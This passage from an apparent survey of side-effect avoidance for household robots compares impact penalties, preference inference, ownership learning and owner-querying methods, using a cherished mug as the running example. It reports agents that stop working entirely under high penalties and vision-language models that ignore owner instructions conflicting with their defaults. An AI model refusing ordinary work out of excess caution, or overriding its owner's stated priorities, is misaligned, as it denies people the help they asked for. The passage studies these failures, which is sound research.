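Goals closer to real household tasks could make this problem worse. Turner and colleagues suggest that a small set of somewhat relevant goals may be enough in practice, such as those of an agent trained to handle vases, clean and make things. A household set might include serving coffee, but a robot that has thrown away the father's mug can still serve coffee in the other one. The argument from shared goals works best for things that many goals depend on, such as a clean floor. A keepsake may serve no purpose that a duplicate beside it couldn't.

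### Future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason for minding side effects at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. So the designer adds a bonus for being able to carry out a future task that the agent does not yet know:

bonus(s) = λ · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

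Each future task i is to bring about a particular state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is now the number of steps the task would take from s. The agent collects the full bonus when its current task ends, and a small share of it at each earlier step. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal state the same probability.

In this simple form, the bonus brings back interference, because the agent takes the sushi from the customer in case a future task needs it. To prevent this, the researchers imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start, and give credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. In a world without chance events, the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′) then replaces Vᵢ(s), where s′ is the inaction baseline. They prove that this produces the same incentives as relative reachability. The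 calculation for the mugs therefore still applies, and destroying either one loses the agent half of the bonus.

Experiments in five small grid worlds supported the design. With the baseline, an exact version of the bonus avoided interference and side effects in the four worlds where the researchers could compute it. A plain reward for reversibility failed whenever the task required an irreversible step. In the fifth world, which was too large for the exact method, a neural network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

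The three measures differ in where a designer could put information about the owner:

| Measure | Baseline | Deviation | Where human values could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Doing nothing for one step, with a simulated future | Average loss of reachability over all states | A weight for each state |
| Attainable utility preservation | Doing nothing for one step | Total change, up or down, in what the agent could achieve on auxiliary goals | The choice of auxiliary goals |
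| Future tasks | Doing nothing from the start | Loss of expected success on a later task | The probability of each task |

Suppose the designer replaces the average with a weighted sum, giving 0.7 to the state in which only the father's mug is intact and 0.1 to each of the other three. The penalty is then 0.2 for destroying the unwanted mug and 0.8 for destroying the father's. With λ at 2, the robot gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 by clearing the unwanted mug. Clearing the father's as well would add 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the robot stops, and the owner gets her best outcome of +1. But the designer would have to know which mug was the father's to choose those weights. Krakovna and colleagues suggest in both papers that an agent could learn such weights or probabilities from human feedback, and leave this to future work. Lindner and colleagues call how to specify the value of side effects "still an open problem".

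### The case for caution without knowledge

A strong enough penalty still saves the father's mug. With λ above 2.67, a robot using relative reachability leaves both mugs where they are, so the owner gets 0 instead of −499. This works even if the designer has never heard of the father and the owner never answers a question or puts up a label. She misses out on only the 1 unit of welfare that removing the unwanted mug would have brought, which is a small loss compared with losing her father's mug.

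The trade-off improves if the robot has a third option, such as putting the mugs in a labelled box in the cellar instead of the rubbish. With γ at 1, relative reachability does not penalise moving a mug, because the robot can fetch it again. So the robot can clear the shelf and keep both mugs, and the owner can sort through the box later. The penalty makes the robot favour actions that allow mistakes to be corrected, which is useful because the robot cannot tell which mistakes matter.

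*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) provides the best evidence of how much useful work such caution prevents. The researchers used SafeLife, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earned rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked areas, and its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. They did not design this number to be related to green cells.

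The penalty reduced the side-effect score to 27.8%, 63% and 39% of an unpenalized agent's score on three of the four tasks, and to about 75% on the fourth. The penalized agent earned less reward than the unpenalized one on one task and at least as much on the rest. Turner and colleagues suggest that the values of different goals are so closely correlated that preserving the value of one tends to preserve the value of many, including the true goal.

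The results also include some warnings. Replacing the compressed number with a random combination of pixels reduced side effects by 48% on one task, but reportedly only slightly on the others. To the researchers' surprise, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. On two tasks, a cruder penalty on every changed cell preserved more green patterns than the auxiliary goal did, but it earned less reward.

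SafeLife's main limit for keepsakes is that its side-effect score counted every green pattern alike. The score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. SafeLife therefore supports the claim that general caution can protect fragile things with a modest loss in task performance, but it doesn't test whether an agent can protect the one of two identical objects that its owner values.

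### What caution costs

A robot that leaves everything alone gives up a lot of value when there is a lot to clear. Suppose a garage holds 1,000 similar objects, one of them cherished, and that, as on the shelf, clearing an ordinary object is worth +1 to the owner and clearing the cherished one is worth −500. A robot that clears everything gives her 999 − 500 = +499, and one that touches nothing gives her 0. The most cautious robot therefore does worse than the most careless one, and both fall far short of the +999 she would get from a robot that knew which object to spare. She might also switch off a robot that leaves her garage full, and it would then stop protecting everything else.

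Sometimes the robot cannot avoid a loss. If it has to knock one of the two mugs off the shelf to reach a leaking pipe, the owner would immediately know which to keep, but relative reachability gives 0.5 for each, and raising λ raises both penalties equally. The same tie can arise between the father's mug and a 30-dollar vase. Comparing their prices would break that tie, but it would lead to the wrong choice.

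Lindner and colleagues describe a case in which an impact measure gives the more harmful outcome a smaller penalty. An agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Of the reactions it can choose, the one with the least waste may produce mostly poison, while another produces more waste but only harmless gas. If the penalty weight λ is high, the plant stands idle, and if λ is low, it may release the poison. The robot on the shelf would do something similar if it could spare a heap of junk only by sacrificing one keepsake, because a penalty that counts changed objects is smaller when only the keepsake is lost.

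A designer also can't safely find λ by trial and error. A common approach is to start with a high λ and reduce it until the agent begins to do its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that with steps of a fixed size, the agent may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. With relative reachability on the two mugs, even the smallest steps can't prevent this jump, because the robot goes from clearing neither mug to clearing both just below 2.67. Turner and colleagues tested high values of λ. In their 2019 grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished a task that ended on reaching the goal, and in SafeLife, agents with a very high λ stopped moving altogether.

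*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises λ after each harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target. The method also allows any scoring function to replace an auxiliary goal, so a designer could include a model that looks for signs of sentimental value. Adjusting λ is a sensible way to manage errors that recur, but if a robot destroys the one mug an owner has from her father, raising λ afterward does not help her.

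### Penalising losses to other people

The three measures are also limited because they concern what the *agent* can do. If the robot puts the father's mug on top of a wardrobe that only the robot can reach, the robot keeps all its options, but the owner can no longer reach her mug. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) proposed penalising an agent for what other people lose.

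They consider an agent that completes its task before anyone else acts, and note that a household robot working while the residents are out roughly fits this description. The agent has a set of value functions V, each of which gives the worth of any final state to somebody, and a probability P(V) for each. In the version closest to a side-effect penalty, the agent receives this extra term when it finishes:

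α · Σ P(V) · min(V(s_end), V(s_start))

The "caring coefficient" α sets how much other people count. Taking the smaller of the two values means the agent loses reward for leaving somebody worse off than at the start and gains none for leaving them better off. A second version also rewards improvements, and a third uses only the most pessimistic value function with nonzero probability.

One of their examples is similar to the mug case. Three agents are trying to reach an exit, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through. An agent that gives the owner no weight crosses the garden. With a caring coefficient of 1, it takes the longer path, and with 10, it also accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence that keeps others out. The agent didn't have to infer how the owner felt about the garden from observation, because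 the researchers had written the 20 into her value function.

In another experiment, two agents shared a single key to a workshop. When the first agent cared even slightly about the second, it took one extra step to return the key, and the second agent's total reward rose from −123 to −33. An agent with the right information about what others need can be considerate with very little effort.

Suppose α is 1 and the robot earns 1 for each mug it clears from the shelf. If a mug is cherished with probability *p*, clearing it scores 1 − 500*p*, so the robot clears the mug when *p* is below 0.002 and leaves it alone when *p* is above. This is better than guessing λ, since the threshold follows from what is at stake for the owner. But the threshold is the same for both mugs. The pessimistic version leaves both on the shelf if there is any chance that they matter. If the robot learned that the left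 mug was the father's, it would clear only the right one under either version.

So the robot must know whose values count, what each person might value, how likely each possibility is and how to compare one person's losses with another's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say that they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution of value functions, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. They mention watching the environment, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. Crowdsourcing would work for gardens, since most people dislike strangers trampling their flowers, but a crowd would probably value the father's mug as a plain mug worth about 8 dollars.

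An agent may still cause harm if it does just enough good to offset it. A robot could destroy the father's mug and make up the 500 with months of excellent housework. The owner would be no worse off in total value, but few owners would agree to this trade if the robot had asked first.

Later proposals need different information about people. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, call a side effect negative if it prevents another agent from reaching a goal that it could have reached before. Their planner keeps as many goals achievable as possible, but it needs a list of those goals, and the list would have to include "drink from my father's mug". *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a penalty that compares each step with doing nothing and averages only the negative changes across several value functions.

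In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the agent preserves people's power to pursue a range of possible goals. It needs a model of how they would behave given each goal, but does not need to learn their actual goals. This would protect against the mug being left on top of the wardrobe, because the objective depends on what the owner can reach. It would not single out the father's mug, because keeping the left mug and keeping the right one are both possible goals.

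Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a large impact penalty as a signal to ask for feedback, instead of subtracting it. Both mugs would set off the signal, since D is 0.5 for each. The robot still couldn't tell which mug was the father's, but it would stop with both intact and ask someone who knows.

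## How much can an agent learn by observation alone?

A robot that asks an owner about her mug has to interrupt her, and she may be out. It could first look at the state of her home and watch how people there handle things for evidence of what she values.

### A room as the result of past choices

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes the strongest case for this kind of inference. People have usually lived in a home for years before a robot arrives, so the home already reflects much of what they want. Suppose the robot finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room. Careless people would probably have knocked it over by now, so the residents must have been walking around it. The robot can infer that it should do the same, even though nobody mentioned the vase.

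Shah and colleagues call the resident Alice. They describe her reward as a weighted sum of features, r(s) = θ · f(s), where f(s) lists the features of state s, such as the number of broken vases, and θ contains the weight she puts on each. The robot observes only the present state s₀, so it has to consider every history that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

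The sum runs over all sequences of T past steps that end in s₀, and p(s₋T) is the probability of a sequence's starting state. For each step, π is the probability that Alice would choose the action taken if her weights were θ, and P is the probability that the action would lead to the next state. The model assumes that Alice is roughly rational, choosing almost at random between options that are about equally good but nearly always taking the best one when it is much better. The robot looks for the weights that are most probable given s₀ and a prior over the weights, then adds the resulting reward to its task reward.

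Each trip Alice makes across the room without breaking the vase is evidence that she cares about it. As a simplified example, suppose she would break it on half of her trips if she didn't care, and never if she did. After one trip, the vase is twice as likely to be intact if she cares as if she doesn't. After ten trips, it is 1,024 times as likely.

The researchers named their method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) and tested it in small grid worlds. In one, the robot earned a reward only for reaching a purple door, and a vase stood on the shortest path. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase. It also inferred a small liking for carpets, because Alice's likely routes crossed them. The table compares RLSP with relative reachability in five of the tests:

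| What the robot should do | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near Alice's usual route | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Continue collecting apples, as Alice had been doing | Failed | Succeeded |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, although the task reward did not mention the train | Failed | Succeeded |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Succeeded | Failed |

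The battery test shows what inference can add to an impact measure. Using up a battery is irreversible, so relative reachability penalised it. RLSP inferred that Alice would approve of using another battery, because one had already gone and the train was still running.

The last test shows a weakness in RLSP. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. RLSP therefore gave the vase a weight near zero, and the robot broke it. The robot did better with less information. When it did not know where Alice had started, it also considered histories in which she would have passed the vase, and so it avoided breaking the vase.

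Shah and colleagues gave the robot an exact model of its world and a list of features that already included broken vases. They also had to sum over every possible history, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, a version that samples histories by simulating backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts the last action, and another predicts the state before it. The method then simulates forwards from that earlier point, using its current estimate of what Alice wants. If the estimate is that she wants the vase broken, the forward simulations break it, but the backward ones cannot, because they start from an intact vase. The method adjusts θ to reduce this mismatch.

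From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance in much the same way, although it sometimes fell over. It did less well on ordinary running, scoring 5,730 for running backwards from one snapshot, compared with 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewarded states that resembled the snapshot, scored 12,443 but could not reproduce the balancing.

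Deep RLSP can also learn its own features from experience, so designers would not have to list everything that might matter. But when Lindner and colleagues returned to the room with the vase, they had to supply the features by hand, because the doors there were just particular locations and nothing about their appearance would have led a network to treat them as important. The father's mug would not look important to a network either.

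### Letters in a shoebox

Suppose a woman keeps her late father's letters in a shoebox under her bed and has not opened it for eleven years. Beside it is another shoebox full of instruction leaflets for appliances she no longer owns. The robot finds two dusty boxes. People often leave both treasured letters and forgotten leaflets undisturbed for years, so the probability of the scene given her values, p(s₀ | θ), is about the same whichever box she cares about. The robot therefore has almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

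She has kept both boxes for eleven years, but this is weak evidence that she wants what is inside. Keeping a shoebox under a bed takes no effort, and people keep many things only because they haven't got round to sorting them. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example, in which Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess does not reveal how clean he would like it to be.

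The evidence would be stronger if she had carried the boxes through several house moves. Suppose people throw out a forgotten box in 30% of moves and never throw out a treasured one. A forgotten box then has a 24% chance of surviving four moves, so survival multiplies the odds that a box is treasured by about four. But both of her boxes survived the same moves, so this would not help the robot choose between them. The robot would also need to know about the moves, which it could not learn about by looking under the bed.

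A robot whose task is to clear things away faces a further difficulty. Shah and colleagues note that the reward inferred from a room usually favours keeping it as it is, while the task usually calls for some change. They added the two rewards together, but suggested that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

Other researchers use observation to learn where people like to keep their things. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot learns from watching a user arrange objects and from what is already in the room, then places the remaining objects to suit that user. It might learn that she keeps mugs on the left of the shelf, but it would not learn from this how much she would miss any of them.

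### Why behaviour alone does not settle preferences

Even if the robot had watched the woman closely enough to predict everything she would ever do, it could not work out what she wants without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

One model divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. The robot can observe only her behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless.

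For example, suppose the woman never drinks from her father's mug. She may treasure it and sensibly protect it. She may have no preferences and act purely out of habit. Or she may want to get rid of the mug but systematically do the opposite of what she wants. The last two explanations can fit everything she does just as well as the first, even though they sound absurd.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and the absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure. If one explanation fits, so does the one that reverses both the reward and the planner, and the reversal adds very little to the program. An explanation that most people would accept has to describe many human biases in detail, so it is probably longer. This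 last step is informal, and the results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if a person acts perfectly rationally. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews work on this ambiguity and notes that combining observations from several environments can reduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this need not help when the person's degree of rationality is also unknown.

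People nevertheless infer each other's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about how wants lead to actions, which they call normative assumptions. Shah and colleagues' assumption that Alice is roughly rational is one of these. If the robot makes the same assumption and sees the woman wrap one mug in three layers of newspaper before a move, it has good evidence that she values that mug. Inference can therefore work despite the theorem, but designers have to supply some assumptions. Even sensible assumptions are not enough for the shoeboxes, because she has treated both boxes the same way.

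### Whose mug is it?

A robot can often learn who owns an object more easily than what the object means to them. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That’s Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns about ownership partly from people's objections. If the robot has a rule against throwing away things that belong to somebody, and a person stops it from throwing away a block, it can apply Bayes' rule:

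P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) · P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot initially gives Ann a 30% chance of owning the block and Ben an independent 20% chance, since people can own things jointly. The chance that at least one of them owns it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. After the objection, Ann's probability rises to 0.3/0.44, or about 68%, and Ben's to about 45%. If another rule forbade throwing away anything red and the block was red, the robot would learn nothing about its owner from the objection.

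The system also predicts owners from an object's position, its colour and when each person last handled it. Tan and colleagues simulated three people and 20 blocks, with each person's blocks placed close together. Told who owned half the blocks, the system predicted who owned the rest with about 90% accuracy. In another test, it had to throw away everything it was allowed to while learning the rules from corrections. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher who was not involved, told Science News it was "an open question" whether the approach would work in more realistic settings.

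*Whose Is This?* describes a test in a more varied simulated home, with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects. The robot had a week's record of 3,425 interactions with the objects and knew each person's role and occupation. A language model combined this information with the owners of nearby and similar-looking objects. Without asking questions, it identified exactly the right owner or owners for 57% of the objects. Choosing whoever used an object most often did better, at 65%. When the robot could also ask the family, it reached 99% after about 28 questions.

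Borrowing and sharing explain much of the difficulty, since the person who uses an object often shares it with other owners or doesn't own it at all. Mistakes can also spread from one object to another. In one run, the robot labeled the son's cup as his mother's because its guesses about other objects supported that conclusion. The researchers assumed that the records of who used what were reliable, which may not be true in a real home.

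Since both mugs belong to the same woman, a rule against throwing away anything she owns would protect her father's mug but also stop the robot from clearing the other one. Tan and colleagues' system allows for exceptions, such as a robot that may handle all of Blake's possessions except his favourite pencil. Ownership can't explain this exception, because all the pencils are Blake's, so somebody has to tell the robot about it.

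Records of use could even lead a robot to protect the wrong mug. The woman may drink from the shop mug every morning because she is afraid of breaking her father's, and a robot that treated frequent use as a sign of value would protect the shop mug. The person who cares most about an object may also not be its owner. If her brother was just as fond of their father's mug, a robot that knew only that the mug was hers would have no reason to consider him.

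### What models know about people in general

Large language models are trained on human writing, so they may supply some of the assumptions that people share. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot tidying a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car alone, though they might put away a toddler's toy car. In the paper's system, a language model generates questions about each object, the robot takes close-up photographs, and a vision model uses these to answer the questions. The language model then selects an action.

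The researchers tested the system on photographs of 308 objects from 70 cluttered surfaces. For each object, five annotators chose the most appropriate of five ways to tidy it, and the majority's choice counted as correct. Asking questions and taking close-ups improved the system's accuracy by an average of 27.7% compared with deciding from the first description of the scene. But the annotators agreed only 67% of the time, and even a person who could see every photograph was less accurate than the researchers had expected. Kwon and colleagues suspected that in some cases no single answer was right for everyone, so a robot would have to ask the user. Current vision models would detect more than the older one they used, but people would still disagree about what to do with the same object.

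General knowledge helps most when the relevant clues are visible. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) describes a robot vacuum that used GPT-4o to decide whether to start cleaning a living room. Although the images were partly blocked and taken from a low viewpoint, the model generally identified what people were doing and weighed cleanliness against respect for them.

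Han and colleagues tested such judgements on a much larger scale in RobotValues. Language models wrote the scenarios, using profiles of respondents to a 64-country survey. The models also wrote reactions from the people each possible action would affect, and used these reactions to label the action with the value it served. The final set has 59,612 actions, about seven for each image.

In the first test, ten vision-language models used in robotics chose the actions they considered most appropriate. They tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave privacy a low priority. In the second test, the researchers told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action in 65% to 80% of cases when that value agreed with their default choice, but in 13% to 25% of cases when it conflicted, which is about the same as choosing at random.

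Even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction in at most 29% of cases, so misunderstanding the actions does not fully explain the failures. A robot running such a model might keep tidying after its owner told it to put keepsakes before tidiness. The problem may be fixable, since additional training on the benchmark raised one model's success rate in conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. Most of the ten models were small, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

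RobotValues does not test whether a model can tell a cherished object from a worthless one. People appear in 98% of its images, and their behaviour often hints at which objects matter to them. When a woman has paused over a box of mementos, the model can see that the box may matter. If she had gone to work and left the box closed, the model would have much less evidence.

Without such clues, an agent can still use general knowledge to estimate how often people cherish a given kind of thing. If the robot opened the two shoeboxes, a language model would presumably rate handwritten letters as far more likely to be precious than leaflets about a toaster. But opening the boxes could invade the woman's privacy, and these models gave privacy little weight.

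### The cost of acting blind

To calculate the harm this ignorance does, let *p* be the probability that the owner cherishes an object, *b* the benefit of removing any object, and *L* her loss if she cherished it. As before, *b* is 1 and *L* is 500. Here we also count the benefit of the free space when the robot destroys the cherished mug, so that outcome totals −499 instead of the earlier −500.

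A robot with full knowledge would remove only the worthless objects and earn (1 − *p*)*b* per object on average. A robot that cannot tell objects apart has two main options:

- If it keeps everything, it earns 0, so it falls short of full knowledge by (1 − *p*)*b*.
- If it discards everything, it earns *b* − *pL*, so it falls short by (1 − *p*)*b* − (*b* − *pL*) = *p*(*L* − *b*).

The best it can do is choose the option with the smaller shortfall. Choosing at random between them would give a result somewhere in between. With *b* = 1 and *L* = 500, the shortfalls per object are:

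| Probability that an object is cherished | Keep everything | Discard everything | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.499 | Discard |
| 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.998 | Either |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 9.98 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 249.5 | Keep |

Discarding is better only when *p* is below *b*/*L*, which is 0.002 here. Even then, it is better only on average, and all the harm comes from destroying the few things that somebody loved.

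The robot also has to estimate *p*, and underestimating it increases the shortfall much more than overestimating it. If the robot estimates *p* at 0.001 when it is really 0.02, it discards everything and falls short by 9.98 per object instead of 0.98. If it makes the opposite mistake, it keeps everything and falls short by 0.999 instead of 0.499.

Observation reduces the shortfall only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose *p* is 0.02 and a vision system flags 90% of cherished objects, along with 10% of worthless ones. About 0.23% of the unflagged objects are cherished. This is above the threshold of 0.2%, so the robot should keep everything, as it would without the system. If the system flagged 95% of cherished objects, the share would fall below the threshold. The robot could then discard the unflagged objects, and the shortfall would drop from 0.98 to about 0.60. If the objects were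 identical, the system would flag cherished and worthless ones at the same rate, so it would not help.

The shortfall is also the most a perfect answer from the owner could be worth. At *p* = 0.02, this is 0.98 per mug, so asking is worthwhile only if her time and annoyance amount to less than that. The figure is small compared with 500 because a robot without an answer can leave the mug on the shelf. If it had to destroy one of two mugs to reach a leaking pipe, and knew that she cherished exactly one of them, she would lose 250 on average from a guess, so a perfect answer would be worth 250.

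## Which questions should the agent ask the owner?

The owner could tell the robot in one sentence which mug to keep, but a house holds thousands of objects and she won't answer a question about each one. The robot needs a way to choose what to ask. Research on preference elicitation (finding out what a person values by asking questions or offering choices) has produced several methods, which differ in what the robot must already know about her.

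### Permission before change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh sort the features of the robot's world into three groups. The robot knows it may change the free features, such as its own position, and must not change the locked ones. It doesn't know whether it may change the unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the owner gives permission.

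The robot then looks for the best plan that changes only free features. Zhang and colleagues find it with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

such that, for every state s′, Σ x(s′, a′) = γ · Σ x(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) + start(s′),

and x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

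x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ, so the sum to maximise is the expected total discounted reward. The equation for each state s′ ensures that the robot acts there only as often as it arrives. The term start(s′) is 1 for the state where the robot begins and 0 for all others. Setting x(s, a) to zero for every state with an unauthorised side effect keeps the robot out of those states. This works like an infinite penalty, except that the owner can lift it for one feature at a time.

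On the shelf, each mug is an unknown feature, so at first the robot leaves both. If the owner says the right mug may go and the left may not, the robot clears only the right one. The owner gets her best outcome of +1, and the designer doesn't have to choose a λ.

### Which features are worth asking about

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and would leave it dirty. The robot could instead go through an open door, push one of two boxes out of the way and open a second door. It could also reach the second door by walking around the boxes, which takes longer. The robot doesn't know whether the boxes contain something fragile, but the owner does.

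To decide what to ask, the robot works out its best plan for each set of permissions the owner might give. Zhang and colleagues call these plans dominating policies. If the owner allowed everything, the robot would cross the carpet. If she protected only the carpet, it would move the first box and open the second door. If she protected that box too, it would move the second box, and if she protected both boxes, it would walk around them.

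A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. The carpet, the first two boxes and the second door are relevant. The third box and the third door are not, because the robot would never use permission to change them. So it loses nothing by not asking about them, whatever the owner would have answered.

Finding the relevant features could take a lot of computation, since the number of possible sets of permissions doubles with each feature. The researchers' algorithm starts with every feature free to change and adds locks only for features that some plan has changed. It also skips any set of locks that an earlier plan satisfies. In the room with the switch, this saves it from solving 11 of the 16 cases that the four relevant features produce.

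This filter works well when the task is narrow. A robot clearing one shelf has no reason to ask about the piano downstairs. But if it has to clear a garage with 1,000 objects, every object is relevant, because the robot would remove each one if it were free to.

### Choosing one question

Suppose the robot may interrupt the owner only once, to ask about at most k features. Let Q be the set it asks about and C the set she would in fact allow it to change. Then u(Q, C) is the value of the best plan after her answer, when the robot may change only features that are in both sets, besides those it already knew were free. The maximum regret of asking Q is

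MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where Q′ is any other set of k features. It measures how much better the robot could have done with a different question, in the worst case. The minimax-regret query is the set Q with the smallest maximum regret.

The following example adapts one from the researchers' slides. The robot can take four routes and may ask about two rugs:

| Route | Rugs it crosses | Cost |
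|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 10 |
| D | None | 20 |

Asking about rugs 1 and 3 limits the robot's regret to 1. In the worst case, the owner would have allowed both 1 and 2, and the robot takes route B at a cost of 1 when it could have taken A at a cost of 0. Asking about rugs 1 and 2 may seem natural because the lowest-cost route crosses them, but it can lead to a regret of 10. This happens if the owner protects rug 1 and would have allowed rug 3, because the robot takes route D at a cost of 20 when it could have taken C at a cost of 10. Asking about rugs 2 and 3 is the worst choice, with a maximum regret of 20.

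Zhang and colleagues use such cases to show that a greedy method, which asks about whatever the most promising plan would change, can choose badly. They compared the methods in 1,500 trials on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot had to cross the grid to reach a switch, and it had an incentive to cross carpets because every square without carpet carried a random penalty of up to 1. There was always one safe route along the edge. The researchers scored each question from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (useless).

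Their algorithm always found a question that scored 0, with much less computation than checking every combination. The greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of the ten relevant carpets. As this number approached ten, the choice stopped mattering because the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

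Minimax regret needs no estimate of how the owner will answer, which suits a robot that is new to a house, but the robot may use its one question to guard against an unlikely answer. With the mugs and k = 1, the robot has no reason to prefer either question, since both have a maximum regret of 1. If it asks about the left mug and that is the father's, it leaves both on the shelf. If the father's is the right one, the robot clears the left, so the father's mug stays on the shelf in both cases.

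The owner can also give conditional permission. Zhang and colleagues consider doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them before it finishes. With this option, the greedy method used both of its questions on one door, asking whether the robot could open it and whether it could leave it open. The minimax-regret method asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step. Similarly, an owner may let the robot move a mug but not throw it away.

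### When the robot has no safe plan

In the grid experiment, the robot always had a safe route and asked only to find a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, study the case where every known way of doing the task changes something the robot has no permission to change. They do not count staying put as a solution. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has a safe plan or has proved that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the owner. The aim is to reach one of these two results with as few questions as possible on average.

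To choose its questions, the robot needs a probability that each feature is free to change. Suppose it can reach a switch by two routes, both through the same closed door. One route also crosses a rug, and the other requires moving a box. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 that it may open the door, 0.6 that it may cross the rug, and 0.6 that it may move the box.

One plausible rule is to pick the plan most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. The robot then starts with the rug:

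- If the rug is free (0.6), the robot asks about the door, and that settles the matter in 2 questions.
- If the rug is locked (0.4), the robot asks about the box. If the box is locked too (0.4), it has finished after 2 questions, and if the box is free (0.6), it must still ask about the door, making 3.

The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 questions.

Starting with the door is better. Half the time it is locked, so both plans fail and the robot can stop after one question. Otherwise, the robot asks about the rug, and about the box only if the rug is locked. The average number of questions is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

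The researchers' own rules score each question by its expected progress towards either finding a safe plan or proving that none exists. The robot has proved that none exists once every plan includes a locked feature. It has found a safe plan once every blocking set, meaning a minimal set of features that would rule out all the plans if locked, contains a free feature. Here the blocking sets are the door on its own, and the rug and the box together. A "yes" about the door deals with one of the two blocking sets, while a "no" rules out both plans, so the door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. The rug and the box score 0.5 each.

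Different probabilities can reverse the order. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and the rug and the box with probability 0.1 each, this simple score still favours the door, and the agent asks 2.71 questions on average. A more elaborate version also accounts for how likely each ending is. It favours starting with the rug or the box, because both are probably locked, and the agent then asks 2.09 questions on average.

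Both rules came close to the smallest possible average in grids with 10, 12 or 14 carpets, with 200 random layouts for each carpet count. Calculating the exact best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, while the rules took far less time.

The leaking pipe raises the same kind of problem, since the robot can reach it only by knocking one of the two mugs off the shelf. It asks whether it may break the left one and, if the owner refuses, whether it may break the right one. If she is also slightly fond of the shop mug, she might refuse both times, and the robot would conclude that it has no safe plan while the kitchen floods. She would gladly have given up the shop mug to prevent the flood, but a robot that records only "free" or "locked" cannot represent that preference.

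### Asking how much something matters

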